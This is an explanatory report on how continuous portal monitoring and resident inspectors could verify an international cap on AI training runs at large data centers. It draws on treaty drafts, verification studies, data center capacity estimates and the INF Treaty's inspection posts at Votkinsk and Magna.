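# Continuous portal monitoring and resident inspectors at large AI data centers

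## What it would mean to station inspectors at an AI data center

To check that a state is keeping an international agreement, another state or an international body can send people to inspect the facilities the agreement covers. Most of these on-site inspectors stay for a few hours or days, but resident inspectors live at or near a single site, where a team with rotating staff is on duty around the clock. American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk from 1988, while Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah.

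Some researchers want similar posts at AI data centers. The inspectors would check compliance with a possible agreement to cap the size of AI training, which governments would be unlikely to sign unless each could check on the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips, at least at first. No treaty in force puts resident inspectors at an AI data center, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

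### Visits, challenges, portals and residence

The parties may schedule a periodic visit months ahead, or the inspecting party may announce it at short notice. During the visit, inspectors can enter agreed rooms, count equipment, read logs and question staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, picture inspectors who count a data center's chips and install security cameras. After they leave, inspectors depend on equipment they left running, such as those cameras, and on traces of a violation that last until the next visit.

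In a challenge inspection, one party acts on a suspicion and demands to see a particular place, often one that the host state (the state on whose territory the site lies) never declared. Challenge inspections are the tool for checking hidden sites, but inspectors see the site only briefly, and the host can clean it up before they arrive.

Portal monitoring does the reverse, covering a very small part of the site all the time. Inspectors patrol the fenced perimeter but work mainly at the portals, the few controlled openings through which large items must pass. They check what goes in and out day and night, but usually have no right to enter the buildings.

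Inspectors who live inside a site also have standing access to the working areas, normally with an escort, a host-state official who witnesses their measurements. This arrangement lets inspectors see the most, but it also exposes the host's secrets the most. In a mixed arrangement, a team might live at the gate and enter the halls a few times a year.

### Behind the fence

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company documents, counts a group of nearby buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometers, which is a loose definition for planning a perimeter. The largest site today, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had three working buildings in late October 2026 and took part of its power from gas turbines across the state line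 in Mississippi, according to Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*. Anyone setting up portal monitoring there would first have to decide where the site ends.

The smallest unit of interest is the AI chip, which one person can carry. Several chips sit together in a server, alongside ordinary processors and memory. Servers slide into racks, cabinets somewhat taller than a person, which stand in long rows in windowless halls. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading chips, sells systems that wire 72 chips together in one rack. An internal network of cables and switches joins the racks so thousands of chips can work on one job. Fiber links connect the building to the outside world.

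Nearly all the electricity that enters the halls turns into heat, so much of what an outsider sees is cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the Memphis site, lists a battery facility and 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough chillers for about 200 megawatts. Long arrays of large fans followed in 2026. People often confuse IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, with total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead and is typically 20 to 50 percent higher. At the end of October, Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1,680 megawatts of total facility power.

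Deliveries to such a site continue long after it opens, because operators add hardware while earlier halls are running. In a single entry dated 1 November 2026, Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates*, records a rise from 201,600 to 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips at OpenAI's Abilene campus in Texas. To keep a reliable chip count, a portal team would have had to account for every crate.

### Training, inference and two units of measure

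An AI model consists mainly of weights, numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training creates or changes a model. The chips repeatedly process batches of data, calculate how each weight should change to improve the result, and share those corrections over the internal network. Inference runs a finished model to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can do both, so inspectors can't tell which is happening just by seeing that the chips are there.

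Training requires chips to exchange bulky corrections to the weights, while a chatbot's answer is a short string of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very low-bandwidth connections outside it. Such a group could still serve text to users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number used in a training run measures the run's size. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. In this section, "prohibited training" means any run above that limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit to train.

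FLOP measures work done, but comparing sites also requires a unit of capacity, because a hall full of new chips can do several times the work of a hall full of old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76.

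### The largest sites in late 2026

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's list covered 99 AI data centers with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with overhead. Not all were running yet. An earlier version of the list, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reproduced on 18 November, had 76 sites in operation and 20 under construction. The table shows the five largest by computing capacity, one of China's largest and, in the last row, a mid-sized site used below for comparison.

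| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |
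| Los Lunas, New Mexico (until late October) | Meta | 87 | 100,000 |

All of these figures are estimates made from outside the data centers. Epoch AI says in the explanation accompanying *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The uncertainty can be wider for chips. Cottier and Bye give Horinger a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

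The biggest sites have capital costs of tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and Abilene at $31.2 billion. Colossus 2 stood at $35.8 billion in the summer, when it had 946 megawatts, and it has grown by about a third since. Elon Musk wrote on 6 December that it would roughly double within about 30 days, though that is only a goal. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so inspection teams sized for this year's largest campus would be too small by the time they were recruited.

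Most of the large sites are in the United States, with 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Malaysia has two near Singapore. China had three of the world's 60 largest in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*), and by early November Epoch AI was tracking at least four there. Europe has little of comparable size. Winer used a public database to calculate a total of 1,074 megawatts for the 27 European Union countries by the end of 2026, which is less than Colossus 2 alone. The largest of these sites, at Béthune in France, has 120 megawatts.

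These lists are far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database held 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. More than half was therefore elsewhere, much of it presumably in smaller data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several locations, so stationing inspectors only at the largest sites would leave a way to cheat. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wanted to cheat to use it, and they conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

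### A reference site

The reference site in this section is a data center with a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of this size was the largest in the world in September 2024. It would now have about one-fifteenth the capacity of Colossus 2, but it would still be large. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" of at least this capacity, according to the think tank interface, and the central estimate for Horinger is somewhat smaller.

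Meta's Los Lunas campus matched it almost exactly until an expansion that Epoch AI logged on 26 October 2026. Before the expansion, the campus held about 39,500 B300 chips, used 87 megawatts of IT power (between 105 and 120 with cooling) and had cost $3.3 billion. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill about 550 racks.

How long would such a site need to break the limit? Epoch AI equates the 1,112,000 H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had in the summer with 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. That makes about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> for each H100-equivalent and 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> for the reference site. Real training runs do not reach the theoretical peak. Scher and colleagues assume half of it when they estimate the price of a run, which leaves 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Dividing the limit by this rate gives the time:

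10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours.

With 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and about half as fast, the run would take five and a half hours. At Colossus 2 it could take as little as eleven minutes, if a single job could use the whole site efficiently. Operators usually divide a site among many jobs, and a run using a tenth of the reference site would take a little over a day. Even then, the whole violation could happen between weekly visits.

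### Missiles and models

Portal monitoring works at a missile plant because the treaty limits missiles, which are heavy, many meters long, and slow to build. A missile has no military use until it leaves the factory, and it can leave only through an opening large enough for it. Inspectors who control those openings can therefore count missiles without seeing the assembly line.

A trained model is a file. With a trillion weights at one byte each, it would be one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A fiber link of 100 gigabits a second could send it out of the building in 80 seconds, and guards at the loading dock would not see the transfer.

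A model also doesn't have to leave the data center to be used. Its owner can run it on the chips that trained it, while users on other continents send questions and receive answers over the same cables that carry the site's other traffic. Scher and Thiergart see some promise in combining close monitoring of the site with security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving. But keeping the weights inside would not prevent a violation of a cap on training, because the violation is complete before anything leaves the site.

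Chips are different because they have to come in and out through doors. Inspectors at the portals could help confirm that declared chips stay where the host says they are, and could notice new hardware arriving. They would need to search far smaller packages than missile inspectors did. They could not tell from the gate what the chips compute, unless they also had instruments on the power supply or the network, or the right to go inside.

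### Detection, cost and acceptance

The case for stationing inspectors permanently at an AI data center depends first on whether they would detect violations that periodic visitors would miss. A resident team is there during the three hours when the reference site breaks the limit, while a visitor would probably miss them. But this helps only if the inspectors can tell training from inference as it happens, and periodic visitors may do nearly as well if a training run leaves traces that last until their next visit. False alarms also matter, because a team that reports a violation whenever the site is busy would soon lose credibility.

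A resident post also costs money every year for housing, instruments, escorts and enough staff to cover every shift. This may be a small sum next to a site that cost $3.3 billion, but it is more than a few visits a year would cost, and the total grows with each site that the agreement covers.

Finally, the host governments and the companies that own the chips would have to accept the inspectors. Models and training methods are valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the risks of their own proposal. The burden would also fall unevenly. If the agreement put resident inspectors at every site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would have to admit them to more than two dozen sites, according to Epoch AI's figures. Horinger would be exempt, based on the central estimate for November 2026.

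## What treaty drafts and verification studies ask of on-site inspectors

Several research groups have worked out how states could verify an agreement on AI, and most of them would send inspectors into data centers. They draw on past treaties, chip and network engineering, and interviews with specialists. Nobody has tested an inspection post at a working AI data center, and the feasibility ratings and timetables below are the researchers' expert estimates.

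The designs differ mainly in whether inspectors remain at the gate or enter the data halls, whether they are stationed permanently or only until better instruments exist, who employs them, and which sites get them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed text is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft is strict because MIRI holds that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably kill everyone.

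The agreement lets anyone carry out a training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling the authorities. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval, and larger runs are illegal, with possible exceptions for areas such as medical technology. A separate ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, because many of those are already public and nobody can withdraw them.

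Training runs in the middle band require inspectors. Before a run starts, the operator must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors representing the United States and China check at the facility that the code uses only approved techniques. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before training begins, and they may not take away any data or storage devices.

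At a large site, this would effectively require resident inspectors. The reference site can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 100 seconds, so almost any serious training job there would need both signatures, and flying inspectors in for each one would make little sense.

The draft also reduces the number of places to watch. Within 120 days, each country must move every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A group that small would need two years to reach the upper threshold. Operators must then give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and let inspectors watch the transfer. Broken chips count as working ones until the authorities certify their destruction. These rules would suit a team posted at the portals.

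Article V requires that inspectors be able to reach the declared facilities. For example, a visiting team should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any covered group of chips within 12 hours. That would be fast enough for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which needs about 12 days for a prohibited run, but the reference site could finish four such runs in those 12 hours.

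Article VII goes further. The parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster. The possible methods are:

- inspectors in person;
- tamper-proof cameras;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic;
- mechanisms on the chips, some of which could switch them off remotely;
- operators' declarations of what their chips are doing;
- reruns of declared jobs to see whether the declarations are true.

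The article says only that the methods "may include" these, so the agreement's technical agency could use cameras and sensors instead of human inspectors. If no available method gives enough assurance, the operator must power down the chips, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

In their notes, Scher and colleagues compare this with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at the missile plants could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the site. Scher and colleagues think similar perimeter monitoring at a data center could provide some clues from power draw, heat and network bandwidth, but for reasonable assurance they would likely want a combination of cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors inside.

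They relax the rule for military and intelligence sites, which might have more automated verification and less physical access for foreigners. They do this to make the agreement easier to accept, but concede that some parties may find the difference unfair. A worse problem is that a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at such a site, and the automated methods that would replace inspectors there are the ones that Scher and colleagues consider immature.

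The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. During the wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which amounts to a day of portal monitoring. But each inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Resident inspectors would not need a vote because they would already be on site.

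### Portals and cameras in the mechanisms report

Scher and Thiergart, in a report written for MIRI a year before the draft, treat portal monitoring as a way to keep track of chips. Data centers already have fences and cameras, which would probably be enough if inspectors shared control of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring where routine visits are too infrequent to catch an operator moving chips between visits. Inspectors would point their own cameras at the chips inside the halls to see whether anyone adds, removes or alters them.

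The report rates jointly monitored portals as highly feasible within two years. "High" means that the report identifies no major technical hurdle, and the two years include both design and installation. The estimate assumes worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks. The report calls its assumptions very optimistic and expresses low confidence in most of the ratings. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, makes the bolder claim that inspections like those under the START nuclear treaty, together with cameras for continuous monitoring, could begin almost immediately with current technology.

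The table compares the portal with other mechanisms in the report.

| Mechanism | What inspectors would learn | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Where the chips should be | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored perimeter and portals | Whether chips enter or leave | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power or network traffic | What kind of job may be running | High | 1 to 3 years |
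| Inspectors who review code | What a job does | Medium | 1 to 2 years |
| Trusted data center for reruns | Whether a declared job really took place | Medium | 1 to 6 years |
| Secure processor sealed in with the chip | What the chip is doing | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The mechanisms that reveal something about the computing either take longer than the portal or have a lower rating. Code review is not technically hard, but it exposes the most valuable secrets on the site. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard these secrets as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

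This is one reason they like the idea of limiting the connections between small groups of chips. An operator could do this with modified network equipment, and no inspector would have to read any code. Inspectors would check in person and by camera that the limits stayed in place. The job is modest, but resident inspectors would have an advantage over visiting ones, because an operator could rewire the hall after a visit and restore it before the next.

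### Six layers, and none of them is an inspector

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives people a different role. The paper draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, and three of its authors work at the research organization RAND. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One layer uses security features built into chips. Two use separate devices, with one relying on taps that intercept data passing between chips and the other on sensors such as power meters. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

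Baker and colleagues do not count resident inspectors as a layer of verification. The people they rely on most already work in the industry, and some of these workers would have to take part in a violation or keep quiet about it. A whistleblower program requires no new technology, but its success depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Interviews fail if accomplices lie well. The layers that use chips and devices could eventually give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress on many open problems.

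Much of the difference from the MIRI draft arises because Baker and colleagues want to catch larger violations, in which thousands of chips work for several months. At the rate assumed for the reference site, even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. An uneasy employee or an intelligence agency has time to report a project that lasts for months, but can usually report a prohibited run that takes an afternoon only after it has finished.

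*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, relies heavily on equipment for verification. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, yet still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes begins with building special-purpose verification hardware and installing it in the data centers.

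*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals, lists human inspectors as part of the Oxford design too. Inspectors would presumably be needed to confirm that the hardware was genuine and that the host had not bypassed it. Seven of the eight proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues, include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. There is thus wide agreement that inspectors should enter data centers. The comparison does not show whether there is agreement on resident inspectors, because it uses a single category for all on-site inspectors, whether they visit twice a year or live near the site.

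### At the gate or in the halls

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a digital gate, which is the closest any of these designs comes to relying on guards at a physical gate alone. The inspecting party would monitor the data center's link to the outside world. For all traffic in and out, it would record the time and a hash, a short code that identifies a piece of data without revealing it. It could later ask the operator to show that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic. If they do, the inspecting party can be satisfied, without examining each server, that the chips did no undeclared work.

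The method depends on capturing everything that goes in or out. Someone with a drive in their pocket could bring in training data or take out a finished model without using the link. The site would therefore need a physical gate as well as a digital one, and the guards would have to search people as thoroughly as crates.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by contrast, proposes placing full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organizations, much as American regulators keep resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Because the paper deals with a ban on certain kinds of research, which people can do at their desks, the auditors would be stationed with researchers rather than at the chips. An AI system would screen code, and perhaps experiment logs and documents, for signs of forbidden work, and might show human inspectors only the findings relevant to compliance.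 The MIRI draft also allows for embedded auditors from the United States and China in such organizations.

Whether inspectors stay at the gate or work inside depends largely on what they need to learn, since a team at the gate can count the chips but cannot see what they compute. The researchers who worry most about leaks try to limit what a person inside can see. They prefer a camera aimed at a rack, or a device that reports only a yes or no, to an inspector who reads the code. The MIRI draft allows inspectors to read the code, at least for medium-sized training runs, and relies on supervised access and a ban on removing data to prevent leaks.

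### For good, or until the instruments are ready

Scher and colleagues see human presence largely as a stopgap. Remote monitoring would be possible in theory, but they believe current technology has security holes that chip owners could exploit. Until that changes, they see continuous on-site monitoring and switching the chips off as the two options.

They also estimate the length of the wait, drawing on earlier work. They allow two to five years to develop mechanisms that would stand up to a state cheating in secret. Deploying them would take another four years if it meant waiting for new chips, or one to two years if technicians could retrofit chips that the authorities were already tracking. The total is three to nine years. Nearly all of that time still remained when they wrote, since they knew of no significant progress in the year or more since the original estimate.

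*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, judges physical inspection usable now but objects that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This is true of the periodic and surprise inspections the survey considers. A resident team would close the gaps between visits but need even more labor.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose relying from the start on a global monitoring network rather than resident inspectors. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and telemetry that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site if the network flagged something unusual or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

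The argument for remote monitoring comes from history. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used it eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, keeps cameras and seals at nuclear facilities. Those instruments are inside the facilities, but most of the data for the proposed AI monitoring network would come from outside the data halls. Scher and colleagues think outside signals give only clues. If they are right, an early agreement would have to put people on site or keep many chips switched off. But if a mix of grid data and volunteered telemetry can expose a prohibited run, visits may be enough.

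The stopgap could also last longer than planned. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. A monitoring device that took five years to develop might be out of date by the time it was installed.

### A rival's inspectors or an international body's

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements to examine who did the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two parties, the states inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 percent. In multilateral agreements, states inspected each other under 53 percent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected under 26 percent, and an existing outside body inspected under 21 percent.

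Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, attribute the pattern to the number of parties. Two governments can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate. Governments also find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as political if it comes from a neutral body. They therefore propose a new international inspectorate modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chennery and colleagues propose starting with bilateral arrangements for governments to oversee AI labs, and preparing an international inspectorate for later.

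The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the 99 mechanisms come from the same treaties, so the 58 cases represent far fewer separate decisions. The figure also reflects what governments were willing to sign and doesn't show whether inspectors caught any violations.

Another result favors an international body. International inspectorates ran only 21 percent of the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. Thirteen cases are not many, but the result makes sense because a state can easily dismiss an accusation from a rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that states may not use a right to challenge if the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state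 has to make the accusation.

The MIRI draft combines the two models. Its technical agency coordinates the monitoring, but the inspectors who approve training runs represent the United States and China, and the agency must give both governments everything it learns. Scher and colleagues believe neither government would accept a third party's conclusions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, also starts from the bilateral case and examines what past cooperation suggests about the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries.

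This could work at a site in Texas or Inner Mongolia, where one of the two powers is the host and the other has a strong incentive to inspect thoroughly. It would be more awkward in a country such as Malaysia, which would have to admit inspectors from two foreign powers but could not send its own inspectors to their sites. An international body would avoid that imbalance, but it would have trouble finding staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

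### Which sites get a post

The MIRI draft requires monitoring at every declared facility, but stationing people at all of them would be hard. Scher and colleagues allow the methods to differ, and expect the closest monitoring at large data centers that once trained the most advanced models. They also describe a staged alternative, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. That order would also make sense for filling resident posts, since the largest sites can break the limit fastest.

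The number of posts would depend on the threshold the parties set. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers of all kinds had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which by their figures is enough to power roughly 8,000 H100s. Only some of those sites held AI chips, but the industry has grown greatly since then, so a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents could mean posts at hundreds of sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose only visits, and would limit routine visits to the top tier.

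To counter a cheater who spreads training over many small sites, the draft calls for consolidating small clusters into fewer buildings before anyone decides where to put inspectors.

Sites without a post would depend on visiting inspectors, who can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors compare the serial numbers of exported chips with those reported to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. It cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One of them allegedly posed during an inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. To prevent this, the paper proposes checking the credentials of everyone who represents the company against a list submitted in advance. A resident inspector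 who saw the same staff every day would be harder to deceive in this way, but only at the site where that inspector was based.

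## The INF record: inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Under the INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Visiting inspectors did most of the checking. In the treaty's first year, American teams carried out 245 inspections and Soviet teams 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989).

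The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed resident inspectors at one plant in the other country. Americans lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, a town of 22,000 near Salt Lake City. Neither country had previously agreed to round-the-clock foreign inspection of its arms factories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Both posts opened in July 1988 and closed in May 2001.

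### A permitted missile that looked like a banned one

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe and the one that most worried the Americans. The plant also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose range put it outside the treaty, and Soviet negotiators said the USSR would keep making it.

The SS-20 and SS-25 were hard to tell apart from the outside because their first stages looked alike and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history from the Federation of American Scientists, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters. Telling the missiles apart therefore required detecting a 20-centimeter difference inside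 a closed canister in a closed railcar, which no satellite could do.

The treaty let each side keep making one missile stage that resembled a banned one if the other side could watch the gates of the plant that assembled the missile. The Soviet negotiators designated Votkinsk. They also proposed that American inspectors be allowed to use imaging devices there, which is relevant to what happened in 1990.

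The United States had no such lookalike, but for reciprocity it opened Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna to Soviet inspectors. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987 and still made other motors. The inspectors checked that production of Pershing II motors did not resume.

The post at Votkinsk covered only new missiles leaving the factory, but an SS-20 could also have been hidden among the SS-25s at a missile base. At certain SS-25 bases, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs and leave the missiles in view for 12 hours while satellites took pictures. It made six such requests in the first year.

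### Rights at the gate

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (State Department, 1987) gave each side the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plant.

The treaty simplified the site so that 30 people would be enough to monitor it. Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave through a single portal with no more than one road and one rail line, at most 50 meters apart. The host could keep two other exits for smaller traffic, and the inspecting party could put sensors on them. Aircraft could land inside the fence only in emergencies.

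Portal monitoring at Magna required construction. The monitored plant was part of a larger industrial complex, so the Hercules Corporation fenced off 185 acres with two miles of nine-foot double chain-link fence, and the government added a new portal road. A data center campus with scattered buildings and several entrances would need similar work before a gate team could be sure of seeing every truck.

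Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a missile and have its canister opened without having to give a reason. The Soviets could not know which canister the Americans would pick, so every one that left the plant carried some risk of being opened.

The inspecting party could install cameras, scales, sensors and an imaging system. The host was not allowed to interfere with this equipment, but it could examine each piece on arrival and reject anything that could perform functions unrelated to the treaty. The inspectors' living quarters had the same legal protection as a diplomat's home.

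The two posts also depended on each other. If, after the second year, the Soviets stopped assembling the lookalike missile for 12 months in a row, both sides would lose the right to monitor.

### How a railcar left Votkinsk

Colonel Douglas Englund arrived with the first American team on July 2, 1988. They began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter that day and checking everything that left by road or rail. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, a duty officer and three inspectors covered the portal on each shift, and all inspectors worked in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement.

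The two governments later set out the routine in great detail in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which they signed in December 1989. A vehicle went through these steps:

1. At least 30 minutes before a railcar or truck with a length of 14 meters or more reached the portal, the Soviets told the inspectors when to expect it. They also declared whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.
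2. The vehicle came through at no more than 10 kilometers an hour. Sensors in the ground detected it, and infrared beams measured its outline.
3. The inspectors, who controlled the traffic lights and barriers, let anything shorter than 14 meters go.
4. If a longer vehicle supposedly held no missile, the inspectors looked inside. If they found a container big enough for a banned missile or its longest stage, the Soviets had to show that it held neither.
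5. If the Soviets had declared a missile, the inspectors entered the railcar and measured the canister's length and diameter. From March 1990 they also X-rayed part of the missile.
6. For the eight missiles a year that the Americans selected, the Soviets opened the front of the canister so that the inspectors could look in and measure the second stage.

A railcar that left only to turn around also required notice, and two inspectors went with it until it was back inside. On perimeter patrols, inspectors could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it.

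At the end of each month, the team leader wrote a factual report in English and Russian. It gave the number of declared missiles that had left and the measurements, with signed copies of the images. The team leader and an escort signed the report, the Soviets could add written comments, and each side kept an original. As a by-product, the United States received a running count of the large missiles leaving the factory, including the permitted ones.

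A data center team could use much of this procedure for bulky equipment. The host would announce a shipment of racks, and the team would open the truck, count the racks and sign a joint record. The size limits would have to be much lower, since a single rack would fit in a van too small to be searched at either INF post. INF inspectors also checked only what left the plants, because receiving parts could not violate the treaty. Data center inspectors would also need to open incoming trucks, since new chips add computing capacity.

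### Tape measures in Utah

About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna site each week, and the Soviet inspectors observed every one on its way out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they used simple tools such as a measuring tape and a fixed rod, and regularly walked the two-mile fence. They had four television cameras, compared with 28 at Votkinsk.

At first, the inspectors looked for missile stages or cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The 1989 memorandum lowered the length to 3.25 meters. Vehicles that could carry something of that size had to use the portal and let the inspectors look inside.

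The treaty allowed the Soviets an X-ray system too, but they chose not to install one. Instead, the United States agreed to let them look directly at every large missile stage that left the plant and measure it with a tape measure. They saw more of each stage this way than the Americans saw with their X-ray machine. Some American officials admitted that their own side's approach had at times been technological "overkill".

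The Magna rules had exceptions that worked for monitoring rocket motors. Trucks carrying nitroglycerin and other explosives passed without stopping once inspectors had had a chance to measure that type of truck. Inspectors did not measure passenger cars and minibuses at the two smaller exits. A post that counted AI chips could not exempt cars and minibuses, because chips would fit inside them.

The Federation of American Scientists also describes how the United States prepared the privately owned plant for the Soviet inspectors. Hercules employees and managers received training on the treaty and on protecting secrets. Lajoie, the general in charge of American inspections and escorts, told the local press that escorts would accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". Magna had about as many American escorts as Soviet inspectors.

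### Living at the gate

Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. They included electronics technicians, civil engineers, linguists, medical staff and chefs. A few officers and civilians from the government's new On-Site Inspection Agency supervised them and dealt with the Soviets.

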